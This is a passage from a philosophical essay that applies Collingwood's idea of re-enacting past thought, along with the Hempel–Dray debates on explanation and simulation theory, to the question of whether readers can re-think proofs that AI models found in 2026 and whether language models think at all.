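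The content reading makes the doctrine much easier to believe. Two people can consider the same content as easily as they can read the same novel, and neither needs telepathy to do it. (The entry's authors also conclude that re-enactment is not a method, which is a separate dispute.)

But the content view doesn't fit what Collingwood wrote. He gives it to an imaginary objector, who says that Euclid and the reader have the same object but perform different acts. If Collingwood had meant only that, he could have agreed with the objector. Instead, he says that someone who knows another person's thought repeats "the act itself". On the page that the entry cites, he says that the object of thought somehow stands outside time, and that "the act of thought does so too". He also contrasts acts of thought with feelings, whereas the entry groups them together. In *History as Re-enactment*, Dray (1995)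 set out to clarify an idea whose meaning commentators sharply disputed, and this question is one where it is easy to see why they disagreed.

Wording aside, there is probably something right in Collingwood's insistence on acts. A person can believe that all men are mortal, believe that Socrates is a man, and believe on some other ground that Socrates is mortal, without ever drawing the conclusion from the other two beliefs. She has all the propositions but has not gone through the argument. Drawing the conclusion is something she has to do herself. That would be true even if Jane and Jim did the same thing only in the sense that two people can do the same dance.

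The difference matters when a machine writes the argument. If a reader re-enacts content, she can re-think any valid proof in a trace, whoever or whatever wrote it, even a program that picked letters at random. If she re-enacts an act, there must have been an act of thinking for her to repeat. The random program performed none, so she would be the first to think its proof. Whether she can re-enact a language model's proof in this second sense depends on whether the model performs acts of thought.

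On the content reading, Jane and Jim share a thought because each of them considers the same content. If Jim is a loudspeaker, Jane can still understand the syllogism, but she isn't sharing a thought with anyone in the room. So on either reading, a reader who wants to know what a model thought has to ask whether it thought anything, though on the content reading she can understand the proof before answering that question.

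### Re-thinking proofs that models found

Mathematicians did a lot of this in the autumn of 2026. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes a case from November. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network, a combination researchers had wanted for decades. According to the three, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They first verified the argument carefully, then worked to simplify and clarify it.

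A month earlier, models at OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true by setting each of its n variables to true or false. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis was that for some c greater than 0, every algorithm needs 2ᶜⁿ steps. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time has an exponent of roughly n × log log n / √(log n). The factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c greater than 0. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted proofs that aimed for simplicity over the best possible bound, and a month later Cook (2026) reported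 a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

People who can simplify a proof have usually understood it, since they have to know which parts are unnecessary. Checking every step is not enough to understand it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalled that as a new graduate student he spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad, but couldn't give the intuition behind it when his adviser asked. He only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it. As a student, he had gone through Håstad's steps and drawn each conclusion, which seems to be all that Collingwood asks for in following an argument, but he still lacked the intuition his adviser wanted. Collingwood's demand that a reader see the problem and the other possible solutions perhaps comes closer to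 that intuition.

*Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (Aaronson, 2026), a page of blog posts, describes how Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, came to understand a model's proof. She had worked since about 2009 on the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that even very rough solutions to certain systems of equations are hard to find. On 6 October OpenAI released a model's proof of the conjecture. That night she texted Aaronson that the central construction was "some alien craziness". She spent the next few weeks studying the proof with GPT-6 Astra and colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. By the end of the month she was giving two-hour talks that offered other theorists her own "mental map of the proof".

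Aaronson wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in it yet. So the model can't have copied the Unique Games proof as a child copies Euclid off the blackboard. Parts of the proof may come from the people whose papers the model learned from, but nobody had put them together. Either the model thought the argument as a whole or Moshkovitz and her colleagues were the first to think it, and they could understand it without knowing which is true.

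They also did not learn how the model found it. For mathematicians this may not matter much. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that their subject is about understanding and not just getting answers. A person can understand why a theorem is true without knowing its history, as Euclid's readers always have. Collingwood understates the importance of this history when he says that discovering a truth differs from contemplating it later only in its immediacy. His examples of immediacy are mostly feelings, such as shock and triumph, but someone looking for a proof also guesses, tries things that fail and gives up on some of them for good reasons. Those are thoughts, and by his own account a historian could re-enact them if she had evidence of them. She can't recover them by re-thinking the proof, because the finished argument doesn't depend on them.

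Outsiders had little such evidence for these proofs. Anthropic's provenance statement for its refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), records that a research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, in 14 million output tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is as much text as a hundred novels. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the resulting paper's page is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". OpenAI released hundreds of results in October and, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published "10 summaries of the model's reasoning" with them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer objected in *On mass-produced math* (2026) to OpenAI calling these summaries reasoning traces, because they compress the model's attempts.

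Some mathematicians ask a model instead. Bryce Kerr, who worked on a simpler version of one of OpenAI's results about prime numbers, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks AI for the big picture, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. He compared this to asking a human author to explain a paper. This is a sensible way to learn the mathematics, and filling in the details is the re-thinking that Collingwood wanted. But it is a weaker way to learn about the discovery than asking an author, who may remember some of it. OpenAI had not released the model that found the October proofs, so Kerr was probably asking a different one.

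The simplified proofs are also poor evidence of what the model thought. Collingwood identifies an argument by its premises, steps and conclusion, so by his standard mathematicians who change the steps have a new argument for the same theorem, as Pappus did. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a paper on routing traffic through networks, discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 discovered an initial algorithm, which broke up the network in a more complicated way than the published one does. The researchers simplified that part and replaced one of the subroutines, so a reader who follows the published algorithm is re-thinking their version. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes manuscripts such as its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis as "raw research data", which outside experts are to turn into understanding. A historian would want to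 keep the raw version too, because the parts the proof didn't need may be the best remaining clues to what the model tried.

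## Whether re-enactment is a method, and what kind of explanation it gives

Collingwood's commentators disagree about whether re-enactment gives readers a method for using clues to what a thinker tried. His early critics took it for a rather occult technique, but many of his later defenders say it is not a technique.

### The charge of telepathy

In *The Nature of Historical Explanation* (1952), Gardiner set out a "regularity" view, on which we explain an event by showing that events of its kind regularly follow certain conditions, and asked how much of what historians write fits it. Re-enactment fits this view badly. As Boucher reports, Gardiner took Collingwood to be hinting at a kind of telepathic communication with past thoughts, and to be treating knowledge of them as direct acquaintance with them. Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), quotes a remark from Gardiner's book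 about historians who supposedly take "psychological X-ray photographs" of the people they study. Gardiner's article *The "Objects" Of Historical Knowledge*, also from 1952, discusses a short passage of *The Idea of History* that he thinks implies a mistaken conception of historical knowledge.

Collingwood partly invited this reading. He says that the historian performs the same act of thought as Caesar, and that once she knows what happened she already knows why. She has only evidence to work from, as Inspector Jenkins did when he looked in the dustbin, but the word "inside" suggests that she gets hold of the thought by telepathy, which would require no evidence.

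In *Period and Place*, a comparison of Collingwood with Wittgenstein, Sandis adds that Collingwood regarded thoughts as aspects of an action, not as hidden events that precede and cause it. This fits Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon. It helps less with a plan that somebody considered and dropped, because no action expresses the plan and the historian depends on whatever the planner said or wrote down.

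### What re-enactment tells a reader to do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Heikki Saari, Jan van der Dussen and Giuseppina D'Oro with a different reply, that Gardiner was attacking a technique Collingwood never offered. On their reading, historical understanding consists in re-enactment. Van der Dussen, whom Boucher quotes, calls re-enactment "a response to the question how historical knowledge is possible", which is a different question from how to acquire it. Saari, in *R. G. Collingwood on the Identity of Thoughts*, points to Collingwood's claim that a successful historian thinks the agent's own thought and not a copy of it. That claim describes what success is, not how to achieve it. In a related debate about the historical imagination, D'Oro and Ahlskog similarly separate whether historical knowledge is possible from whether anyone has achieved it in a given case.

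Dray shows the difference by comparing two claims. If you say that we can only *find out* why a person acted by putting ourselves in his position, you are recommending a technique for discovering motives. If you say that we can only *understand* why he acted by doing so, you are stating a condition for having an explanation. A historian might find out why an emperor issued an edict from a letter in which he gives his reason, but she would still not understand the edict if she could not see how anyone could have thought it a reason.

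In a 1942 passage that Dray quotes, the philosopher Carl Hempel accepts re-enactment only as a "heuristic device", meaning an aid to having ideas. He describes a historian who imagines how she would act in her hero's place, tentatively turns the result into a general rule, and explains the hero's action by that rule. In his view, whether the explanation is sound depends on whether the rule is true, and she can often explain an action without imagining herself in the role. She may be unable to feel her way into the role of a paranoid ruler, for example, and still explain some of what he did from abnormal psychology.

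Boucher thinks that re-enactment is both a method and a condition of understanding. Collingwood refused to separate theory from practice, wrote in his autobiography about the trouble it gave him in his study of "historical method", and says that a historian can discover a thought only by rethinking it. Boucher seems right about what Collingwood meant, since the steps for reading an edict are hard to take as anything but advice. But he also wants to read "re-enactment" broadly, to include thinking in the same way as a past thinker, so that a historian can work out answers to questions the thinker never asked. The drawback is that an answer to a question Plato never asked may be thoroughly Platonic, but it was not Plato's thought, and a historian would be wrong to report it as his.

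If re-enactment is only a condition of understanding, a reader can reach the thought by any route, such as asking a colleague, drawing a diagram or running the model again. She understands the argument when she can draw the conclusion herself and see why it seemed the right one to draw. Hempel would let her treat her re-thinking as a hypothesis, which she would then have to test. Boucher would also give her a procedure, in which she looks for the question and then for the alternatives and the reasons. These three views differ less in practice than in the literature, because someone who knows what it is to understand a proof has a fair idea of how to go about understanding one. None of them lets her conclude from the re-thinking alone that the thought was the author's.

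### Laws, reasons and forty loaves

Philosophers also disagreed about what a historian explains by re-enacting a thought. Hempel's 1942 paper gave a general form for all explanation. To explain an event E, we need one set of statements saying that events C₁ to Cₙ occurred at certain times and places, and another stating general laws. The evidence must support both sets reasonably well, and together they must logically imply that E occurred. Dray named this the covering law model.

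Historians almost never state any laws. Hempel thought that historians either leave them out as too familiar to mention or offer an "explanation sketch" that further research would have to fill in. Karl Popper, who claimed to have come up with the model first, said that if we explain Caesar's decision to cross the Rubicon by his ambition and energy, we are relying on generalisations about people that are too trivial to interest a psychologist.

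Suppose a baker called Marta throws away forty loaves ten minutes before her shop opens. She has just learned that her assistant put ground almonds in some of the dough, and nobody can tell which loaves are affected. To explain this on Hempel's model, we need a law, perhaps that bakers who find nuts in some of their loaves and can't tell which will throw out the whole batch. This is false, because some bakers would put up a sign and a few would say nothing. We can add the conditions that a child with a nut allergy comes in every morning, that there is no time to make a sign, and that the baker's brother once nearly died of an allergy. Each condition makes the law less likely to be false, but in the end it may cover only Marta, and our confidence in it comes mainly from seeing why those facts would lead someone to throw away the bread. Hempel could fairly reply that we are just bad at stating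 the laws we rely on.

Gardiner himself proposed explaining actions of this kind by fitting them into a pattern. His example is that John hit you with a hammer because he is bad-tempered. In the same way, we could say that Marta threw out the bread because she is cautious. Dray accepts that this makes her action less surprising, but it leaves out the point of it. If we asked Marta why she did it, "I'm cautious" would be an odd answer.

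Dray holds that what we usually want is the agent's "calculation", the considerations that convinced her to act as she did. A rational explanation, as he calls it, shows that what she did was the thing to have done for those reasons. Hempel later set this out as an argument, which for Marta would run:

1. Marta was in a situation of kind C (almonds in some loaves, no way of telling which, the shop about to open).
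2. In a situation of kind C, the thing to do is to throw the loaves away.
3. Therefore, Marta threw the loaves away.

Line 2 is what Dray calls a principle of action, not a law, because "the thing to do" expresses a judgement of value. A baker who sold the loaves anyway would be a counterexample to a law, but not to the principle, because the principle does not describe what bakers do.

The judgement is also made from the agent's point of view. Even if the assistant had really used semolina and Marta had misread the bag, throwing the loaves away was still the thing to do as she saw it. Dray imagines a scale of explanations, ordered by how many unfamiliar beliefs, purposes and principles the historian has to attribute to the agent before the action makes sense. The historian needs evidence for each of them. To see Disraeli's situation as he saw it, she reads his dispatches, letters and speeches,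 and a new document can always upset her explanation. She has to be able to "work" the calculation herself, not just copy down the reasons Disraeli gave. O'Brien argues similarly in *Rationalizing Inquiry and Historical Understanding* that readers of Svetlana Alexievich's literary non-fiction must evaluate people's reasons to gain one kind of understanding of what those people did.

Dray concedes that Marta need not have gone through the calculation. If she saw at once what to do, the calculation is the one she would have gone through if she had had time or been asked to account for herself. This is realistic about people, but it makes a rational explanation weaker than a re-enactment, because there may be no past reasoning to re-think. It also makes such explanations very easy to construct, even for machines. When a room gets cold, the thing to do is to turn on the heating, and a thermostat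 does it. Dray excludes thermostats only by limiting his account to purposive actions, so anyone who uses it has to know beforehand that the action is purposive.

Hempel replied in 1963 that lines 1 and 2 can both be true when line 3 is false. Marta might have been too tired to think, or too short of money. The two lines show that it was sensible to throw the loaves away, but not why it happened. He proposed a different argument:

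1. Marta was in a situation of kind C.
2. She was a rational agent at the time.
3. Any rational agent in a situation of kind C will probably throw the loaves away.
4. Therefore, Marta threw the loaves away.

This brings back a general law, in line 3, and makes Dray's explanation a special case of Hempel's. Hempel is right about the logic, because something has to connect what Marta had reason to do with what she did. But line 3 may not be the kind of law he wanted. If Marta had sold the loaves, we could keep line 3 by saying that she was not being rational that morning. A generalisation that we can keep so easily looks more like part of what we mean by "rational", and if so, it differs little from Dray's principle.

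Neither argument shows that the almonds were Marta's reason. Suppose the oven had also failed, and she threw the loaves away because they were raw in the middle. She knew about the almonds, she was rational, throwing the loaves away was the thing to do, and she did it. Every line of both arguments is then true, but the almonds don't explain her action. The philosopher Donald Davidson made the general point in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not perform it for that reason. He concluded that the reason a person acts on must also be a cause of what she does. To find out Marta's reason, we would want to know whether she would have thrown away properly baked loaves with almonds in them, or put up a sign and sold them.

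### Three senses of "cause"

Collingwood distinguished three senses of "cause" in *An Essay on Metaphysics*. In sense I, to cause someone to do something is to give her a motive for doing it, and she acts freely and deliberately, as a conscious and responsible agent. In this sense, the news about the almonds might have caused Marta to throw the bread away. In sense II, a cause is something we can produce or prevent, and by doing so produce or prevent something else. Doctors use this sense when they say that a mosquito bite causes malaria, and commentators often describe this kind of cause as a handle. Sense III belongs to the theoretical sciences. If the cause happens, the effect must happen, whatever else is the case, and the effect can't happen without the cause.

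Dray accepts much of this, including Collingwood's claim that sense III contradicts itself, but he thinks the list has no place for an ordinary scientific statement such as that a wound caused a scar. A wound does not have to leave a scar, so this is not sense III, but medical theory connects the two, so the statement is more than a tip about how to avoid scars.

Dray also disagrees with Collingwood about handles. Collingwood says that statements using sense II are always general, and that asking in this sense for the cause of an individual thing would be nonsense. Dray replies that historians often pick out, from all the conditions necessary for a particular event, the one that somebody could have changed. Dray seems to be right, and the point matters to anyone who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer on a certain occasion, not just what tends to make models go wrong.

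In Collingwood's main example, a car stops on a steep hill. A passing theoretical physicist explains to the driver that the top of a hill is farther from the earth's centre than the bottom, so it takes more power to drive up than along the flat. Then a man from the Automobile Association holds up a loose cable and points out that the car is running on three cylinders. Both explanations are true, but the driver wants to get moving, and he can do something about a cable. Collingwood adds that if the driver could flatten hills by stamping on them, the physicist would have been right to point to the hill. So which condition we pick out as the cause in sense II depends partly on what the person asking can do. A passenger who wanted to know why they were on the hill at all would need another kind of answer, perhaps that the driver was going to see his sister.

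The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that two explanations conflict only if they answer the same question. D'Oro (2023) bases a defence of the humanities on this in *Why Collingwood Matters*. She argues that scientific progress does not threaten historical understanding, because scientists and historians ask different questions. Similarly, a reader's explanation of why 21 is the right answer to a sum does not conflict with an engineer's explanation of which activations led a model to write "21".

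Readers can't always tell which question an explanation is meant to answer. Dray's example is a remark by the historian G. M. Trevelyan, who describes the smoke over London in the early eighteenth century and says it is no wonder that King William, with his weak lungs, lived at Hampton Court when he could. Trevelyan might mean that people with weak lungs do in fact avoid smoke, or that avoiding it was the sensible thing for William to do. The word "because" can express either meaning, and Dray thinks philosophers can misread such explanations for a long time without making any obvious mistake.

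The questions are not completely independent, either. Someone who says that Marta threw the loaves away because of the almonds means that she acted for that reason, and it would count against the claim if she would have put up a sign and sold the loaves had they been properly baked. Dray is more helpful here than the entry, which treats a reason as the logical ground of an action and contrasts it with anything that came before the action. He says that reasons can be causes. One of his examples is a strike at Newcastle in May 1816, which the historian Élie Halévy said was caused by low wages and the high price of bread. To establish this, Dray says, we have to fill in the strikers' circumstances and beliefs until we can see that they would not have had sufficient reason to stop work without the low wages and expensive bread.

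On this account, reasons and causes differ mainly in standpoint. A striker thinks about wages and bread as reasons for striking. A magistrate who wants the strikers back at work thinks about the same facts as things he might change, though he knows they make up their own minds. If Dray is right, evidence about what would have changed an action can support or undermine a re-enactment of it. So a reader who has found a good argument in a trace can't dismiss an experiment on the model as answering a different question.

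### Using one's own mind as a stand-in

In the 1980s, philosophers of mind began a similar dispute about how people understand each other in everyday life. Many held that we apply, mostly without noticing, a theory about how beliefs and desires lead to actions. On this view, called the theory-theory, an ordinary person resembles Hempel's historian, who relies on unstated laws. In 1986 Jane Heal, in "Replication and Functionalism", and Robert Gordon, in "Folk Psychology as Simulation", argued that we often use our own reasoning as a stand-in for the other person's, which is simpler than applying a theory. We imagine having his beliefs and aims, reason from them without acting on the result, and expect him to reach the same conclusion. This became known as simulation theory.

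One of Gordon's examples is chess players who imagine the board from the other side and decide what to play as if they were the opponent. For someone playing Black, a move that exposes White's queen then becomes bad instead of good. Gordon says players report doing this even against a computer.

Heal's main argument is that a theory for predicting other people's thoughts would have to contain a great deal. To predict what a friend will give as the greatest common divisor of two numbers, we work it out ourselves rather than consult a theory of how she thinks. A theory that could replace this calculation would need to include arithmetic. It would also need to cover law, cookery and everything else people can think about, along with what is relevant to what. Since we can already think about these things ourselves, it would be strange not to use that ability.

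Karsten Stueber connected this with Collingwood in *Rediscovering Empathy* (2006). He argued that a thought is a reason for someone only in the context of her other thoughts, and that no theory can predict which of those will matter. So we have to put ourselves in her place to see the thought as a reason. If Stueber is right, this supports the version of Dray's sentence that uses "understand".

The theory-theorists had a good reply, based on the mistakes we make in predicting other people. The psychologist Ellen Langer sold people lottery tickets and later asked how much they would sell them for. Those who had chosen their own ticket wanted about four times as much, on average, as those who had been assigned one. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols pointed out in 1992 that most people who hear about this experiment don't expect the result. If we predicted others by running our own minds, our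 minds should make the same mistake as the ticket holders, and we should predict the result correctly. A false theory about how people behave would better explain our surprise.

Heal answered by limiting the claim to thinking that responds to reasons. A fondness for a ticket one has chosen is not a conclusion from anything, so we should not expect to reach it by reasoning. This limit saves the theory but leaves a large gap, because someone can re-think another person's argument perfectly well and still miss the factor that determined the decision.

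Versions of the theory differ in how similar the other mind must be to ours. If our reasoning models someone else's as a small wing in a wind tunnel models a large one, the two minds need similar machinery, or we would have no grounds for applying our result to the other person. Heal requires only that the other person have thoughts about the same subject and be broadly rational, so that her conclusions depend on what her beliefs are about, regardless of how her brain produces them. This is close to what Collingwood needs, since he identifies an argument by its premises and steps. But a successful prediction can't establish that the other mind meets even Heal's condition. A chess player who predicts a computer's moves by looking for good reasons may be right every time, although the program finds its moves by searching millions of positions.

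A similar result does not show a similar process. We seldom worry about this with other people, because they have brains like ours, learned to count and argue as we did, and have, in our lifelong experience, made mistakes in the same places. Without that background, a matching answer is very little evidence of a matching process. For example, one can find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 by trying the divisors of 462 from the largest down and stopping at the first that also divides 1071. This gives 21 on the ninth try, and anyone who saw only the answer might assume that the solver had used Euclid's algorithm. A better test is to change the problem and see how the amount of work changes. If 462 is replaced by 463, which is prime, Euclid's algorithm needs seven divisions instead of three, while the other method needs only two tries instead of nine.

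## Whether a language model thinks on purpose

A pocket calculator can run Euclid's algorithm step by step, but nobody supposes that a historian could re-enact its thoughts. So to re-enact the reasoning in the greatest-common-divisor trace, a reader would need more than evidence that the model went through Euclid's steps. Collingwood would also want to know whether the model was trying to find the divisor, since he decided what could be re-enacted largely by whether it was done on purpose.

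### What Collingwood leaves out

Collingwood would say natural events have a history only if they were the actions of a thinking being, and he expects nobody to claim that they are. He also excludes sensations and feelings from history, although they belong to a mind. A historian can sympathise with a soldier who was cold, perhaps because she has been cold herself, but she is then contemplating his cold from the outside. Collingwood calls the principles of biography anti-historical too, because a biography's limits are a birth and a death, which are biological events.

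Collingwood also excludes some thinking. Remembering and perceiving involve thought, in his view, but we do them without being aware that we are thinking, and we can't deliberately revive the habits behind them. His example is Njal, the hero of an Icelandic saga, who advised his friends by second sight. Collingwood grants that this may have been an accepted way for a shrewd lawyer to express sound judgement, but says nobody could write a history of second sight, only collect reports of it.

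This leaves reflective thought, which is thinking done on purpose by someone who knows what would count as success. Someone looking for the cause of malaria doesn't know it yet, but she knows from the start which tests a correct answer must pass. A baby sucking at the breast isn't thinking reflectively. The writer Samuel Butler argued that a baby must know how to suck, or it couldn't do it, but Collingwood replies that Butler was making an unreflective act look reflective.

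Collingwood draws his clearest contrast from politics. A politician has a policy, which may change as he goes along but at every stage comes before the acts that carry it out. Collingwood then imagines a man who "did the first thing that came into his head" and waited to see what happened. That man would not be a politician, and his acts would be a blind force intruding on political life. A historian could date them and trace their effects, but she would have no policy to re-think. Collingwood distinguishes him from certain early Roman emperors, who doubtless had policies, although historians can't discover them.

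### Impulse and emotion

Critics complain that Collingwood's account makes people too rational, since so much of history consists of panics, grudges and habits. The complaint is partly wrong, because he excludes people who act without an aim, but not people who pursue one foolishly. The traveller who goes the long way round because he fears devils in the mountains is thinking on purpose, and a historian can re-think his reasons. But a crowd in a panic is part of history too, and Collingwood's rule leaves the historian with little except its outward behaviour.

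The philosopher Louis Mink replied that the critics had overlooked Collingwood's other books, whose theory of mind includes feelings, desires, perceptions and imagination in the "thought" that historians re-enact. Lawton (2023), in *All History is the History of Emotion*, argues instead that Collingwood deliberately excluded emotion in both *The Idea of History* and *The Principles of History*. She says he thought emotions were fleeting responses to immediate stimuli, which a historian can't experience again and should leave to psychologists. Lawton regards this as a fault in an otherwise excellent theory and tries to correct it with ideas from his other work, including a manuscript on folktales.

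Lawton seems right about feelings as such, since Collingwood plainly says that we do not re-enact them. Mink's reply works better for emotions that supply reasons. If a general takes the longer road because he fears an ambush, the historian can re-think "the pass is dangerous, so we should go round" without feeling any fear, because the general's decision depends on his judgement of the danger. By the same reasoning, a reader who wants to re-enact a model's thought does not first have to settle whether the model feels anything, though she does have to settle whether it had an aim.

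### One token at a time

A system that writes one token at a time looks rather like the man who did the first thing that came into his head. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) makes this worry precise by describing a model as a Markov kernel, whose probabilities for the next token depend only on the text so far. Suppose the program always picks the likeliest token, and the model continues "The cat" with "sat". It will then go on exactly as if somebody else had typed "The cat sat". Unlike a politician, whose policy guides his next act, a model seems to have only the text so far to guide it.

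Højer's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To reason is to think logically and systematically.
2. A system that did this would treat two texts alike if they differed only in ways that make no difference to the logic. If t rewrites a text in such a way, κ should give the same probabilities for x and for t(x).
3. Training a model to predict text rewards it for matching the statistics of its data, and nothing in that training enforces sameness of this kind.
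4. Models do in fact change their answers when someone rewords a problem in irrelevant ways.
5. So what looks like reasoning is a set of regularities that the model has picked up from its data.

For example, a model should find the same divisor whether the user writes "1071 and 462" or "462 and 1071". Højer proposes measuring a model's shortfall as the distance between the two sets of probabilities, which would be zero for a perfect reasoner.

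The fourth premise rests on tests from 2024 and 2025, so it describes models that are now old. The same argument would also apply to people. Højer takes the principle behind the second premise from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed how often people violate it. The third premise is true of the first stage of training, but reinforcement learning like DeepSeek's favours steps that tend to lead to right answers, even if it doesn't enforce logic at every step.

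The comparison with Collingwood's man also fails at an earlier step, because people speak one word at a time too. The man's fault was having no idea what his act would lead to. If a trace opens by proposing to use Euclid's algorithm, the plan comes before the arithmetic and is part of the input to every later step. A traveller who has to keep checking his written itinerary is still following a plan. Some plans may never be written in the trace, and researchers have used probes to look for early decisions in a model's activations. However, a model that learned from millions of human plans would write plans whether or not it had any, so finding one in a trace doesn't show that the model was following it.

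### Evidence, inference and association

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, offer a short argument that no such plan could be the model's own:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, because thinkers are rational by nature.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

Here a rational thinker is one whose inferences are mostly correct, meaning that her starting beliefs entail or support her conclusions. The first premise allows for ordinary mistakes. It rules out only a creature that never responds correctly to its evidence, and Stoljar and Zhang think it is better not to call such a creature a thinker. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager explain the support for the second premise in *How LLMs Might Think* (2026). A model's starting beliefs, if it had any, would concern the statistics of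 English words, such as how often "Paris" follows "the capital of France is". Those beliefs wouldn't support its conclusions, which would be about France itself.

Gottlieb and his co-authors reject the first premise. They argue that an irrational person makes incorrect inferences, that these are still inferences, and that inferring is thinking. They give the example of a mathematics teacher who marks a pupil's inference as wrong but wouldn't say that the pupil had made no inference. The pupil did make an inference, but he gets others right. Stoljar and Zhang have in mind something that never does, and if every "therefore" it writes is misplaced, it's fair to doubt that it understands the word.

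The second premise looks weaker. What people write about Paris is quite good evidence about Paris, and most of us learned from such writing that it is the capital of France. A model can also learn about what strings of symbols describe from the strings alone. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers could then use probes to tell from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they trained a model on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves, it played equally well in games that began with the fourth. Stoljar and Zhang were also writing about the ChatGPT of 2024. If the models that produced the proofs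 of autumn 2026 made any inferences, a great many of those inferences were correct.

Whether the models made any inferences depends on what an inference is. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a person infers only if she *takes* her premises to support her conclusion. She may be wrong that they do, and she need not think about her own thoughts, but the taking is something she does, so we can hold her responsible for reasoning badly. Someone who believes every line of the syllogism about Socrates but has never drawn the conclusion from the premises lacks something like this taking. Traces are full of "so" and "therefore", which people use to mark that they take one thing to support another. But a child copying a proof off the blackboard writes these words too, so their presence doesn't show that the writer made an inference.

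Gottlieb and his co-authors report that other philosophers require less. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require only that a rule built into the mind takes the thinker from one belief to the next because of the form of those beliefs. Cameron Buckner requires only a judgement that the present case resembles earlier ones. His example is lions that usually leave giraffes alone, because a giraffe can kick, but have learned to attack one stuck in a sandy riverbed. A language model could probably meet Buckner's condition. Collingwood's reflective thinker, who can judge her result by a standard she had in advance, is closer to Boghossian's reasoner than to Buckner's lions.

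Gottlieb and colleagues have their own reason to doubt that models infer. In their view, if models think at all, they merely associate, as when the word "unscrupulous" makes somebody think of lawyers. This sort of thinking is arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational, because reasons have no grip on it. They borrow an example from Mandelbaum. A man eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomits, and afterwards the smell makes him feel sick. He finds out that someone had poisoned the fish, so that lutefisk itself was not to blame, but he still feels sick. What might cure him is smelling it many times without harm, which psychologists call extinction, or learning to connect it with something pleasant, which they call counterconditioning. The argument about models is then:

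1. If extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a step from one thought to another, and giving reasons cannot, the step is probably an association.
2. Extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a model's steps, and giving reasons cannot.
3. Therefore, a model's steps are probably associations.

To support the second premise, they consider each way of changing what a model does. They class further training on text as extinction. A model that has only ever seen "sleep" followed by "furiously" will stop writing "furiously" after enough training on Wikipedia. They class training by reward as counterconditioning, because a low score attaches a negative value to whatever the model wrote. Adjusting how randomly the program picks tokens is too indirect to count, like putting an electrode in someone's brain. They deny that talking to the model gives it reasons to act on, though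 it certainly looks that way. Nobody can act for a reason without believing it, they argue, and a model's beliefs would have to be stored in its weights (the numbers set by training), which a conversation leaves unchanged.

The weak point is where they locate beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish standing beliefs, which a model would store in its weights, from its current beliefs, which would lie in its activations and can change during a conversation. Suppose a model misreads 462 as 426, the user points this out, and the model redoes the sum and gets 21. Learning the facts changed the model's answer, whereas it made no difference to the nausea of the man with the lutefisk. The model may well make the same mistake in its next conversation, but so might a person with severe amnesia, who can still reason for as long as she remembers the conversation. Gottlieb and his co-authors also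 work with simple chats and single predictions, and don't discuss long traces, in which a model responds to considerations it wrote down a moment earlier.

If they were right after all, a model would think, but a reader still couldn't re-enact its thought, because a step like the one from "unscrupulous" to lawyers has no aim and so can't succeed or fail. A reader who found a good argument in a series of such steps would have supplied it herself.

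### Having a point of view

Re-enactment also requires a situation as the thinker sees it, and Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, denies that ChatGPT sees situations at all. She considers three accounts of empathy. On the first, we share or respond to another's emotions, but she says ChatGPT has none. On the second, we understand what another person values in the way that she values it. Currie imagines Sarah, an environmental activist in California who must choose between staying to clean up her local beach and leaving to study law. To understand Sarah, we need to know what this beach and these neighbours mean to her, not just that she values "community". Currie says ChatGPT values nothing in this way. On the third, we grasp another's beliefs, but she argues that ChatGPT has none because it never judges a sentence to be true or false. She concludes that ChatGPT lacks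 a point of view, which she thinks must be unified, coherent and responsive to the world, and that users who find one are projecting their own.

The first argument doesn't affect re-enactment, because Collingwood never asked historians to share feelings. The second matters when the thought being re-enacted is a decision. An emperor's edict makes little sense until we know what he cared about, though readers have followed Euclid's proofs for two thousand years without knowing that about him. The third argument would be decisive if it worked, because a thinker without beliefs has no premises to reason from.

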